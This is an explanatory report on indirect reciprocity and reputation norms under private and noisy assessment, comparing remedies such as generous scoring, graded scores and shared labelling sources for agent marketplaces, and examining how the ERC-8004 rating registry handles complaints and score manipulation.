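Theorists record private labels in an image matrix, a table with a row for each judge and a column for each agent judged. Rows can differ because judges see different acts, follow different rules or make separate mistakes. A market of 1,000 agents therefore has a million labels under private assessment, but needs only 1,000 under public assessment, where all the rows are identical. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) defines an agent's "goodness" as the share of the population that regards it as good.

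Three agents are enough to show how one mistake creates another. Suppose a translation supplier, a glossary seller and a host that rents out computing time all regard one another as good. The supplier delivers a job, but the host misjudges it and labels the supplier bad. The glossary seller then helps the supplier with a word list, and afterwards asks the host for computing time.

Under stern judging, helping a bad partner is bad. The host therefore labels the glossary seller bad and refuses its request. The supplier and the glossary seller see the host refuse a partner they label good, so they label the host bad, although the host considers its refusal justified.

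| Judge | Supplier | Glossary seller | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Good | Good | Bad |
| Glossary seller | Good | Good | Bad |
| Host | Bad | Bad | Good |

Only one judgement was wrong, but four of the six labels that the agents give one another are now bad. None of the six will change without another mistake, even if the agents keep cooperating. For example, if the supplier helps the glossary seller again, the host sees one bad agent helping another and keeps both labels bad.

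Under simple standing, any act toward a bad partner earns a good label. The host still labels the supplier bad, but it labels the glossary seller good for helping the supplier, and then provides the computing time. The mistake doesn't spread beyond one bad label, which the host clears the next time it sees the supplier help the glossary seller.

The order of events matters, though. If the supplier had asked for computing time first, the host would have refused, and the other two would have labelled the host bad under either norm. The next table shows how two judges label a donor when they disagree about whether the recipient is good or bad.

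| What both judges see | Judge who thinks the recipient is good | Judge who thinks it is bad, stern judging | Judge who thinks it is bad, simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Good | Bad | Good |
| Refusal | Bad | Good | Good |

Under stern judging, judges who disagree about the recipient always disagree about the donor too, unless one of them makes a mistake. Under simple standing, they disagree about the donor only when the donor refuses to help, which is rare as long as most labels are good.

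In a large population, the host's mistaken label lasts about one round if each agent acts as donor once per round. During that round, one agent on average helps the supplier, and under stern judging the host labels that agent bad. The host is unlikely to meet the supplier, but if it does, it refuses to help and everyone else labels the host bad. Averaged over all possible meetings, this adds about one more bad label. Each mistake therefore produces about two new bad labels under stern judging before the host corrects it, and about one under simple standing.

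Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) reached a matching result in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where reputations can take any value between 0 and 1. For the leading eight, their formula for the growth of a small disagreement depends only on how judges label a good agent that helps a bad partner. The disagreement grows if they label the agent bad, but if they label it good, the growth rate is zero and the formula doesn't show whether the population recovers. A population using simple standing does recover, because once nearly everybody regards the host as bad, nearly everybody also excuses agents that refuse to help it.

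### Why stern judging ends at one half

The eventual level of agreement under stern judging is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the chance that two judges agree about a randomly chosen agent, and let *k* be the chance that exactly one of them makes an assessment error. If they agree about a recipient, they also agree about the donor unless exactly one errs. If they disagree about the recipient, they agree about the donor only when exactly one errs. When agreement has stopped changing,

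*a* = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*k*.

When each agent keeps its own labels under stern judging, the probability *a* that two judges agree settles at 1/2 for any error rate above zero, which is no better than chance. Apart from errors, a judge approves of a donor only if the judge and the donor had the same opinion of the recipient, so half of all labels are good. Under public assessment, stern judging keeps 95% of labels good at an error rate of 5%.

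In *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad*, Le, Bae and colleagues (2025) simulated very rare errors under stern judging by changing one label at a time and letting the other labels settle. The population split into two hostile camps of nearly equal size, and each agent regarded its own camp as good and the other as bad. When judges instead approved of a good agent that helped a bad one, almost everyone ended up in one camp.

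Under stern judging, each mistake can move an agent either way with equal probability, so every division of the population is equally likely in the long run. Nearly equal camps are common only because far more divisions are nearly equal than lopsided. Ten agents can form two camps in 512 ways, if one camp may be empty. The camps are five and five or six and four in 336 of these, and all ten agents regard one another as good in only one.

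### The leading eight against helpers and defectors

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight without shared labels in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Their main simulations had 50 agents, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor had done, and every other agent had a 90% chance of learning it. Each agent independently mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time.

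Agents could follow the norm being tested, help everybody, or help nobody. They tended to copy agents that earned more, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. Hilbe and colleagues measured how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

Simple standing, stern judging and the two unnamed norms each prevailed less than 1% of the time, and defectors took over almost completely. Under these four norms, a bad agent earns a good label by refusing to help another bad agent, so defectors can improve their labels by refusing one another. In a population with equal numbers of norm followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, followers of simple standing regarded 31% of defectors as good, compared with 7.5% for followers of the standing norm, which doesn't reward such refusals.

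The standing rule prevailed 30% of the time and the staying rule 24%. Unconditional helpers tended to displace followers of both rules, and defectors then displaced the helpers. The judging rule prevailed half the time, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and helped no one.

Only consistent standing did well against both rivals, prevailing 89% of the time. Even so, when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of acts that agents observed, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Consistent standing eventually recovers from a single disagreement, but recovery can take so long that new mistakes occur first. It was also vulnerable to a variant that differs only in labelling a good agent bad for refusing a bad partner.

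These results depend partly on how often agents try new strategies. When they did so more often, standing, consistent standing and staying could each coexist with unconditional helpers for long periods and sustain some cooperation, though defectors could still occasionally take over from standing and staying. These findings may be relevant to a market where owners constantly revise their agents.

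### Three levels of cooperation

Simulations like these don't always explain their results. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) developed a way to calculate how goodness is distributed when everyone follows the same norm. They checked it against simulations of 501 agents who all saw every act. Donors did the opposite of what they intended 3% of the time, and each judge independently assigned the wrong label 10% of the time.

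Under the four norms that approve of a good agent helping a bad one, most agents were labelled good by about 90% of the others, the most one can expect when a tenth of judgements are wrong. As wrong judgements became rarer, cooperation approached 97%, the highest level possible when 3% of actions go wrong.

Under consistent standing and the fifth norm, a good agent gets a bad label for helping a bad one, and cooperation reached only about 80%, even when assessment errors were rare. A judge who wrongly labels a recipient bad also labels its good helpers bad, so disagreement spreads. But a helper the judge regards as bad earns a good label the next time it helps anyone, which limits the damage.

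Stern judging and judging both disapprove of helping a bad partner, whether the helper is good or bad, so a bad agent can't regain a good label this way. The cooperation rate under these two rules was at most one half. Defectors can invade stern judging at any ratio of benefit to cost, because agents using it label half of the defectors good, the same share as for honest agents. Judging resists defectors only if the benefit is at least five to ten times the cost.

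The table combines these levels with the results of Hilbe and colleagues.

| Norm | A good agent helps a bad partner | Cooperation with rare assessment errors (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki) | Time the norm prevailed (Hilbe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Near 97% | 30% |
| Simple standing | Good | Near 97% | 0.5% |
| Fourth norm | Good | Near 97% | 0.1% |
| Staying | Good | Near 97% | 24% |
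| Consistent standing | Bad | About 80% | 89% |
| Fifth norm | Bad | About 80% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | Bad | At most 50% | 0% |
| Judging | Bad | At most 50% | 50%, without cooperation |

The norm that does best in the last column is not among those with the highest cooperation, which suggests that keeping labels in agreement is a different problem from keeping out rival strategies.

### The price of approving help to bad agents

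Norms that count helping bad agents as good stop most disagreements from spreading, but they also give good labels to agents that help everybody. To calculate when these agents do better than the discriminators around them, suppose that donors always act as they intend and that *μ*, the rate of assessment errors, is small.

A discriminator refuses to help a share of about 2*μ* of its partners. In half of these refusals, it has mistakenly labelled bad a partner that everybody else considers good, and other judges then label the discriminator bad. In the other half, the partner is widely regarded as bad, usually because it refused someone by mistake earlier. Discriminators therefore help one another in a share 1 − 2*μ* of encounters, and each earns (1 − 2*μ*)(*b* − *c*) over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

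An agent that helps everybody never makes a mistaken refusal. It gets a bad label only when a judge errs, so it earns (1 − *μ*)*b* − *c*. Compared with a discriminator, it receives *μb* more in help and spends 2*μc* more on helping others. Discriminators do better only if

*b* < 2*c*.

Defectors fail to invade when *b* > *c*. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki proved that, in the limit of rare assessment errors and with no action errors, all four of these norms therefore resist both rivals exactly when *b*/*c* is between 1 and 2.

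The running example, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, lies outside this range. In the same model, with an assessment error rate of 5%, a discriminator gains about 1.80 under simple standing, while an unconditional helper gains 1.85. Under public assessment, the discriminator gained 1.90 and had the advantage. Private disagreement reduces its gain by only about 0.1, but that is enough to let helpers spread, and defectors can then exploit them.

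Consistent standing and the fifth norm are stable over a wider range because they sometimes label unconditional helpers bad. A designer therefore has to choose between a norm that supports nearly full cooperation but tolerates unconditional helpers, and one that resists them but loses about a fifth of cooperation because agents disagree about labels.

The limit of 2 depends on what kind of helper appears. A separate analysis, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023), compared all 16 assessment rules that consider the act and the recipient's label. With 10% assessment errors and *b*/*c* = 3, simple standing resisted invasion by all the others. The most lenient of those rules labelled everyone good except when an assessment error occurred, so agents using it sometimes refused help by mistake. An agent that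 helps without ever looking up labels can't make this mistake and is cheaper to build.

The comparison also helps explain why simple standing was so rare in Hilbe and colleagues' results. Their main simulations used *b*/*c* = 5, which favours unconditional helpers. They also let strategies compete from any starting point, including a population of defectors, whereas a stability test checks only whether a population that already follows the norm can keep out a few newcomers. Simple standing may therefore be a reasonable norm for an operator that can install it in most agents at once, but may spread poorly by itself.

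### When some judges are careless

So far every judge has had the same error rate, but real buyers will differ. One may inspect each delivery closely while another uses a cheaper model that skims the log. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, gave each of 100 agents its own rate of assessment errors, usually drawn uniformly between 0 and 50%, and compared payoffs under the leading eight with *b* = 2*c*.

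The Judging norm penalised careless agents most. A careful follower labels most others bad and withholds help from them, while a careless one mistakenly labels some of them good and helps them without getting more help in return. Le and Baek see this penalty as a distinctive strength of the norm, but it protects very little when hardly anyone cooperates. Simple standing supported more cooperation but did not penalise carelessness heavily.

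A second paper explains this weakness. Le and Baek (2025), in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness*, asked whether a rare agent that makes more errors than everybody else earns more under simple standing. With *r* = *c*/*b*, careless agents lose out only if the population's own error rate is below

(3 − 2*r* − √(1 + 4*r* − 4*r*²)) / 4.

This is about 24% in the running example, 15% if *b* = 2*c*, and 3% if *b* = 1.25*c*. A careless agent refuses more good partners by mistake, which saves it *c* each time. Other judges notice these refusals and withhold help if they are accurate, but if they make many errors, they can hardly tell the careless agent from a careful one, and it still gains from its refusals.

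Below the threshold, careful agents have the advantage. Above it, careless agents spread and raise the average error rate, which favours even more careless agents. The norm can then collapse even though every agent still claims to follow it and no defector has entered.

The real threshold for software agents is probably lower, because the model leaves out the computing time needed to inspect a delivery. A careless buyer therefore saves on checking as well as on help. The average error rate of 25% in the first study is also very high, so its results apply more to markets where many judges are nearly guessing than to those with a few unreliable buyers.

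### Two platforms with separate labels

Many markets will fall between fully public and fully private assessment. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, members of a group share labels, which may differ from another group's. Separate agent platforms could work similarly, and the image matrix would then need only one row per platform.

Suppose two platforms of equal size have agents that trade freely across both. Each agent acts on its own platform's labels, both platforms see every act, and each assigns the wrong label 5% of the time. Under stern judging, an agent has a good label on its own platform 95% of the time, because it always acts correctly by that platform's labels. But because the platforms judge separately, they eventually agree about only half of all agents, and an agent has a good label on the other platform only 50% of the time. Donors help in about 73% of encounters,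 even though each platform's records look healthy to its own members.

Under simple standing, an agent has a good label on the other platform about 88% of the time, and donors help in about 91% of encounters. A buyer that moves between platforms would still find some suppliers labelled good on one and bad on the other. Under stern judging, half of the suppliers would have conflicting labels, and an operator that looked only at its own labels couldn't tell.

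## Ways to stop private disagreements from spreading

Under private assessment, one mistaken label spreads because each judge uses its own label for the recipient when judging the donor. A remedy can make judges less sensitive to a single mistake or give them the same labels from the start.

### Overlooking some refusals

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes generous scoring, a rule that goes back to judging acts alone. An agent that helps gets a good label. An agent that refuses usually gets a bad one, but with a fixed probability the judge overlooks the refusal and labels the agent good. Judges never consult the partner's label, so disagreeing about the translation supplier can't make them disagree about how to judge the glossary seller's act. Image scoring has the same advantage but leaves half of all labels bad, which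 generous scoring prevents by overlooking some refusals.

In a large population, the probability of overlooking a refusal is

1 − *c* / [(1 − 2*μ*)*b*].

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *μ* = 0.05, this is about 63%. Helping then raises an agent's chance of a good label from about 62% to 95%. A good label is worth 3, so this increase of one third is worth 1, which equals the cost of helping. In a population that uses the rule, every strategy therefore has the same total payoff over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

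| Agent | Chance of a good label | Help received | Cost of helping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everybody | 95% | 2.85 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Follows generous scoring | 92.5% | 2.775 | 0.925 | 1.85 |
| Helps nobody | 61.7% | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |

The gain of 1.85 is slightly higher than the 1.80 from simple standing with private labels. Schmid and colleagues proved that no strategy, however complex, can earn more against generous scoring. Generous scoring also works when partners rarely meet again. In a group of 100 with 5% observation errors, it requires only a 0.6% chance of another meeting by their formula, compared with one in three for direct reciprocity.

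But defectors don't earn less either, so nothing keeps them out. If a few appear by chance, a good label becomes less valuable because defectors never reward it. Helpers then lose more than they gain by helping, and defectors earn more than they do.

Overlooking fewer refusals doesn't fully solve this. If 50% were overlooked instead of 63%, defectors would earn 1.50 and discriminators 1.82, but agents that help everybody would still earn 1.85 and could spread. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) shows that this is a general problem when judges form their opinions independently. An outsider then gets the same net value from each act of help, no matter who receives it. If that value is positive, the outsider does best to help everybody, and if it is negative, to help nobody. Under generous scoring, it is exactly zero.

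The right probability also depends on *b* and *c*, which differ between a glossary that takes little work and a long catalogue. Schmid and colleagues point out that agents needn't calculate it, since agents in their simulations came close by trying strategies and copying successful ones. In groups of 50, however, cooperation fell quickly once more than one new strategy appeared per generation. Owners who keep revising their agents could cause the same decline.

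### Generosity when judges use context

Generosity helps less under the leading eight norms, where judges do consult the partner's label. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares generous assessment, where judges sometimes give a good label when the norm prescribes a bad one, with generous action, where donors sometimes help a partner they regard as bad. The table gives the results for the standing norm with 5% perception errors. The first two rows describe a population with equal numbers of norm followers, unconditional helpers and defectors. The last row comes from simulations in which agents could change strategy.

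| | No generosity | Generous labels | Generous help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers' labels for one another that are bad | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Followers' labels for defectors that are good | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |
| Time that defectors prevailed | 65.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% |

Generous labels make disagreements worse because other agents don't know about them. If the host privately decides to overlook the supplier's failure, it will blame the glossary seller for refusing the supplier. Even without perception errors, a 5% chance of a generous label led followers to label one another bad 4.1% of the time.

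Other agents can see generous help, so it doesn't create this kind of disagreement. But it reduces the donor's payoff by *c*, and the donor can also lose its good label if others think the recipient is bad. Generous help improved only the staying norm, which prevailed 27.4% of the time with it and 24.3% without it. The best rate of generous help was about 8%, and defectors still prevailed more often than the norm.

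A judge could instead try to work out which bad acts were probably accidents. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) models judges that know the error rates and the share of good agents, and use Bayes' rule to estimate whether a donor is good. Judging this way reduced cooperation under four of the five norms tested, all except image scoring.

A calculation suggests why better reasoning does harm. Suppose 5% of intended help fails and judges misread 5% of acts. If 90% of agents are good, a judge that sees an agent refuse a good partner will label it good 47% of the time. If 99% are good, that rises to 91%. A cheat therefore passes more easily for an honest agent that had an accident when more of the market is honest. Even if the judge's estimate is correct, the cheat then faces little threat of a bad label.

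### Scores instead of two labels

Another remedy is to let each judge keep a running score for each agent. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) uses scores from −*R* to *R*. An agent gains a point for an act that is good under the judge's norm and loses a point for one that is bad. Judges treat an agent as good if its score is 0 or higher. They otherwise apply the leading eight norms unchanged, so this is not image scoring.

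Suppose the host gives the supplier a score of +3 and then misreads a delivery. The score falls to +2, but the host still regards the supplier as good. The host therefore approves when the glossary seller helps the supplier, and the mistake doesn't spread. When the only possible labels were good and bad, the same mistake turned four of six labels bad under stern judging.

Even a short scale gives a lot of protection. If scores can only be −1, 0 or +1 and judges get 5% of assessments wrong, the share of bad labels under stern judging is roughly calculated to be about 0.3%, instead of one half.

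Schmid and colleagues also followed a single disagreement in a population with *R* = 3 and no further errors. Recovery was at least as likely as with two labels, and took no longer on average. Under all eight norms, the recovery time grew in proportion to the number of agents, *N*, whereas with two labels it can grow as fast as *N* log *N*. This difference matters more in larger markets, and faster recovery leaves less time for new errors to occur before the population has recovered from the old one.

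With scores from −5 to +5 instead of two labels, observers labelled agents more accurately under all eight norms, and standing and staying did best. Followers of the judging norm, who had ended up thinking everyone bad with two labels, now thought well of one another, though they often labelled unconditional helpers bad. Four of the eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. In the two-label simulations, average cooperation rarely passed 65% under the best norm.

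People seem to judge in a similar way. In the experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, participants rated reputations as good, neutral or bad. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing to help a bad recipient left it unchanged.

The drawback of numeric scores is that judges react slowly to real cheating. An agent with a score of +5 can cheat five times and still count as good. It can also cheat on every second job indefinitely, with its score moving between 0 and +1. Schmid and colleagues compared labels using populations of agents that always helped or never did, so their comparison doesn't cover this kind of cheating. A marketplace could subtract four points for a bad act and add one for a good act, which would limit a careful cheat to one job in five. An honest agent's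 score would still rise on average at a 5% error rate, but the scale would have to be long enough to absorb a mistaken four-point deduction.

### Looking at two acts before judging

A judge with access to an agent's history can decide from several past acts instead of keeping a score. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, studied judges that observe *M* acts and give a good label if a large enough share of them look good. The simplest successful version, which they call "look twice, forgive once", requires only one good act out of two, like the two-act version of image scoring discussed earlier.

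With *b*/*c* = 5 and 2% errors in both action and assessment, a population using this rule cooperated in more than 99.8% of encounters under both image scoring and stern judging, even though all labels were private.

The judge must tolerate one act that looks bad. If it requires both acts to look good, checking a second act only doubles its chances of finding a mistake. The next table shows the effect in the running example, with stern judging, private labels and 5% assessment errors. It assumes each judge picks the acts at random.

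| Acts observed | Requirement for a good label | Good labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It looks good | 50% |
| 2 | Both look good | 32% |
| 2 | At least one looks good | 99.7% |

Under the tolerant rule, honest agents get bad labels so rarely that judges have little to disagree about. About one judge in ten gives a defector a good label.

The rule has trouble with agents that cheat only sometimes. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that agents that help every partner with the same probability can invade a population that uses the rule. Under image scoring in the running example, an agent that skips about 15% of its jobs at random earns 2.05 over one turn in each role, while a discriminator earns 1.99. A mixture of tolerant and strict judges can keep such agents out. A few strict buyers might therefore help a market, even though a market of only strict buyers would collapse.

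More data isn't always better. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let agents choose how many acts to observe, with no penalty for observing more, the population usually settled on the smallest number above one. Judges with more information recognised one another's honesty more reliably, but they were also more forgiving toward less-informed judges, who could sometimes refuse to help them and still keep their good labels. Larger samples did better when errors were very common or when helping gave the recipient far more than it took from the helper.

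A market also needs enough tolerant judges to start with. Under stern judging, a small number of tolerant judges can't spread among defectors, because they give some defectors good labels and then help them without getting help in return. An operator that supplies the default software for most buyers could avoid this problem by making tolerant judging the default.

### How much sharing is enough

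Agents can also share their opinions or consult a common source, instead of judging independently as in the remedies above. How much this helps depends on the norm. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, compared private with public labels for 100 agents, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and 3% errors in both action and perception. With private labels, each agent saw only 1% of acts. Every trial started with only discriminators. The table shows in how many of 100 trials defectors made up less than half the population after 100 generations.

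| Norm | Private labels | Public labels |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 97 | 100 |
| Simple standing | 77 | 100 |
| Image scoring | 72 | 75 |
| Shunning | 35 | 100 |
| Stern judging | 9 | 100 |

Stern judging doesn't sustain cooperation without shared labels, but staying hardly depends on them. In the trials where cooperation lasted, staying produced slightly more cooperation with private labels than with shared ones (95.2% against 94.1%), because unconditional helpers survived alongside discriminators. But the trials started with discriminators, which favours every norm in the table, and cooperation with private labels tended to collapse eventually in longer runs.

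Agents reach agreement slowly when they gossip in pairs. If 1,000 agents disagree about the supplier and each adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen agent, the expected disagreement falls by only a thousandth, because most of the copying just moves opinions around. Halving the disagreement would take about 690 such rounds. Asking several agents works much better. If 90% of agents think well of the supplier, an agent that asks three others and follows the majority will think well of it 97% of the time. In an evenly split market, though, asking three agents is no better than asking one.

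A common source works even faster. Suppose agents use stern judging and copy some of their labels from one source, which judges every act by the same norm. The source and the agents each err in 5% of their assessments.

| Share of labels copied from the source | Good labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 100% | 95% |

It takes less copying to restore the incentive to cooperate than to restore the good labels. In the running example, helping a good partner becomes worthwhile once agents copy about one label in nine. Copying half of the labels provides most of the benefit, so a marketplace doesn't have to force every buyer to use its ratings.

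### A public monitoring body

Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) studied a labelling body with several members in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*. Each member judges independently, and the body announces a good label if enough of them agree. A body of two usually produced as much cooperation as a larger one.

The best voting rule depends on the norm. Under image scoring and shunning, where a mistake can start a chain of refusals, the body should announce a good label if even one member approves. In the running example, if two members watch the same act and err independently, this rule raises the share of good labels under image scoring from 50% to 97.5%. Under simple standing and stern judging, Radzvilavicius and colleagues found more cooperation when both members had to approve. In the same example, requiring both approvals lowers the share of honest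 agents with good labels from 95% to 90%, but only one defector in 400 has a good label.

Agents won't necessarily follow such a body, so Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced one follower into a population of 50 discriminators that judged for themselves, to test whether following would spread. Under stern judging, following a strict body tended to spread. Under simple standing, following a large body spread unless the body was extremely strict. Following a tolerant body of several members did very well under image scoring but usually had no clear advantage under shunning. Once everyone followed the body, agents that went back to their own judgement did worse, because they sometimes refused partners whom everyone else considered good.

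The same pressure to conform makes a bad source hard to abandon. Random errors are the milder problem because, as Okada and colleagues note, judges who share a mistaken label still agree on whether a refusal was justified. Under stern judging, 80% of agents would still be in good standing if a shared source got 20% of its labels wrong, compared with 50% if labels were private. Under simple standing, about 90% are in good standing even with private labels, so a shared source helps only if its error rate is below roughly 10%.

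Bias is worse than random error. Suppose a source always labels the same fifth of suppliers bad, perhaps because it can't read their delivery format. The share of good labels is again 80%, but these suppliers can never recover, because no buyer has a different opinion of them and might give them work. They gain nothing by helping, so they do better to cheat when they get the chance. Once they cheat, the bad label is accurate, which makes the original bias harder to detect.

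*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information. The title of a 2022 study makes a stronger claim: *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. *The social leverage effect* models institutions that monitor cooperation, in which the monitors stay honest partly because their own reputations are at stake. A rating service has little of this incentive to be careful if its buyers can't tell when its ratings are wrong.

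Judges can also agree more without a central source if they take the donor's point of view. When the host sees the glossary seller refuse the supplier, it can judge the refusal by the glossary seller's label for the supplier instead of its own. Radzvilavicius and colleagues report that this restores much of the lost cooperation. A software agent could publish its label along with each refusal. But they also note that an agent that wants to avoid helping could claim to consider all its partners bad. Labels published before the request arrives would be harder to fake.

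### Adding personal experience

A buyer that has dealt with the supplier before can use its own experience as well as the supplier's reputation. In *Tolerant integrated reciprocity sustains cooperation in a noisy environment*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) proposed refusing a partner only if it defected against you and also has a bad reputation. If each of these signals were wrongly bad 5% of the time, independently of the other, an honest agent would be refused only once in 400 encounters on average.

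*Reputation or personal experience?*, published by Springer Nature Communities, explains that a buyer's own good experience can keep a mistaken bad reputation from starting a chain of refusals. In simulations by the same researchers, a rule that combined personal experience with reputation sustained cooperation under more norms than strategies based only on reputation. Its advantage was clearest when errors were common, and it worked best with the standing norm.

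Schmid and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that combining personal experience with third-party information never made cooperation possible where neither would have sustained it alone. But in their model each agent keeps a single label for a partner and updates it from both sources, so the latest observation overrides earlier ones. Yamamoto's group keeps the two signals separate, so a good one can offset a bad one. The Yamamoto result also concerns how well cooperation survives errors in simulations, rather than whether an equilibrium exists.

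The combination needn't be as lenient as theirs. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (2024) found that agents can reach stable, large-scale cooperation by combining their own experience with their friends' opinions. For a buyer's agent, friends might be a few other buyers whose past reports matched its own experience.

Personal experience is scarce in an open agent market. About half of the buyer–provider pairs in the x402 data shared only one payment. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, stress that experience and public reputation aren't interchangeable. If a buyer treats having no experience as a good signal, a cheat that never deals with the same buyer twice will never be refused, however bad its reputation becomes. Buyers should therefore judge strangers on reputation alone and apply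 the lenient rule only to providers they have used before.

### What each remedy asks of a designer

| Remedy | What the designer has to provide | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Generous scoring | Tolerance matched to *b* and *c* | Defectors, once a few have appeared |
| Graded scores | A longer record at each judge | Agents that cheat on up to half of their jobs |
| Two observations | Access to at least two past acts per agent | Agents that skip a few jobs at random |
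| Common source | A source that most buyers trust | Whoever controls or misleads the source |
| Reputation and experience | Partners that meet repeatedly | Cheats that always find new partners |

For a marketplace that already logs transactions, checking two of an agent's past acts is probably the best place to start. Buyers don't have to agree on a source, and the rule works under both lenient and strict norms. Newcomers with fewer than two recorded acts need separate treatment, such as small first jobs. Larger jobs justify checking more acts and applying a stricter standard, because an agent could profit greatly by skipping 15% of them.

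If buyers can't inspect an agent's past acts, a shared source of labels is easier for them to use, but any error or bias in it can affect them all. The source's operator can reduce that risk by publishing the evidence behind each label, such as delivery receipts, so buyers can check a surprising label before acting on it.

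## Correcting false and malicious ratings

A buyer that checks the evidence behind a label may find the label wrong, but this does little for the supplier unless somebody removes it. Suppose the supplier delivered a translation, but the first buyer's software lost it and the buyer gave the supplier a bad label. Correction would remove that label, whereas forgiveness would require the supplier to make up for something it didn't do before getting its good label back.

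An agent can lose a lot while it earns forgiveness, and an innocent agent can lose more than a guilty one. In the model of slow recovery, with *b* = 3, 5% assessment errors and a recovery probability of 0.1, an agent with a bad label misses help worth about 32. A supplier that kept a prepayment of 20 without doing the job is only about 12 worse off overall, while one that did the job and was wrongly labelled loses the full 32.

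Forgiveness also leaves the complaint in the supplier's history. If the marketplace lengthens penalties for repeat offenders, the supplier's next accident counts as its second offence.

### How ERC-8004 handles a complaint

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the identity and reputation of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and rating registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October.

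Any wallet can rate an agent, except those belonging to its owner and approved operators. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that each rating includes the agent's number, the rater's address, a numeric value and tags such as "quality" or "speed". The rater can link to a longer report, which may contain proof of payment. The registry takes the address from the wallet that sends the rating, so nobody can post under another wallet's address without its key.

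Only the buyer can revoke its rating, which it might do if it finds the missing file. The supplier can only attach a response, and ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* lets anyone else attach one too. A draft of the standard published by Ethereum suggests that an agent might use a response to show that it gave a refund, or that an analytics service might use one to mark a rating as spam. A response doesn't change the rating, which still counts toward the registry's average.

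Revoking a rating removes it from the average but leaves it on the blockchain, marked as revoked. If the evidence for a rating is on a linked web page, it can disappear while the rating remains. Quicknode's website shows revoked ratings in an agent's timeline and gives a lower reliability score to agents with many of them. An agent's score can therefore fall because its customers corrected their own mistakes. A rival could also lower the score deliberately by posting ratings and then revoking them.

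The buyer may also have left the market by then, as most buyers in the x402 data seem to do. A buyer that has lost its wallet key can't revoke anything.

### Why the supplier has no veto

Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* gave rated agents more control. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed that an agent authorise a client to rate it when accepting the client's task. The agent would not yet know how the task would turn out, so it couldn't authorise only satisfied clients.

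In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant wanted agents to be able to withdraw this permission later. One of the designers explained that they had deliberately ruled this out, because an agent would have an incentive to revoke permission after every negative rating.

The version of *ERC-8004* now in use doesn't require permission to rate an agent. Another contributor to the discussion of the standard had argued that the requirement discouraged feedback without stopping people from posting ratings through many wallets. But without the requirement, rivals can rate an agent they have never hired.

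### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and rating event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The share that worked may be lower, since a listed service may not respond. They found no registry of independent checks operating on any of the three blockchains.

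The scores are hard to compare because the standard doesn't fix a scale. Raters used the same field for marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even under the tag "review", some gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. Suppose nine customers give the translation supplier 90 out of 100 and a tenth gives it 4 out of 5. The average of the raw numbers falls to 81.4, even though every customer was satisfied. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were not significantly correlated.

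Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. Xiong and colleagues collected data on revoked ratings but do not report how often customers revoked them. Owners had replied to ratings for 8.5% of agents on Base and for almost none on the other two blockchains.

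One rating can move an agent's average to any level, because the registry uses a plain mean and accepts almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

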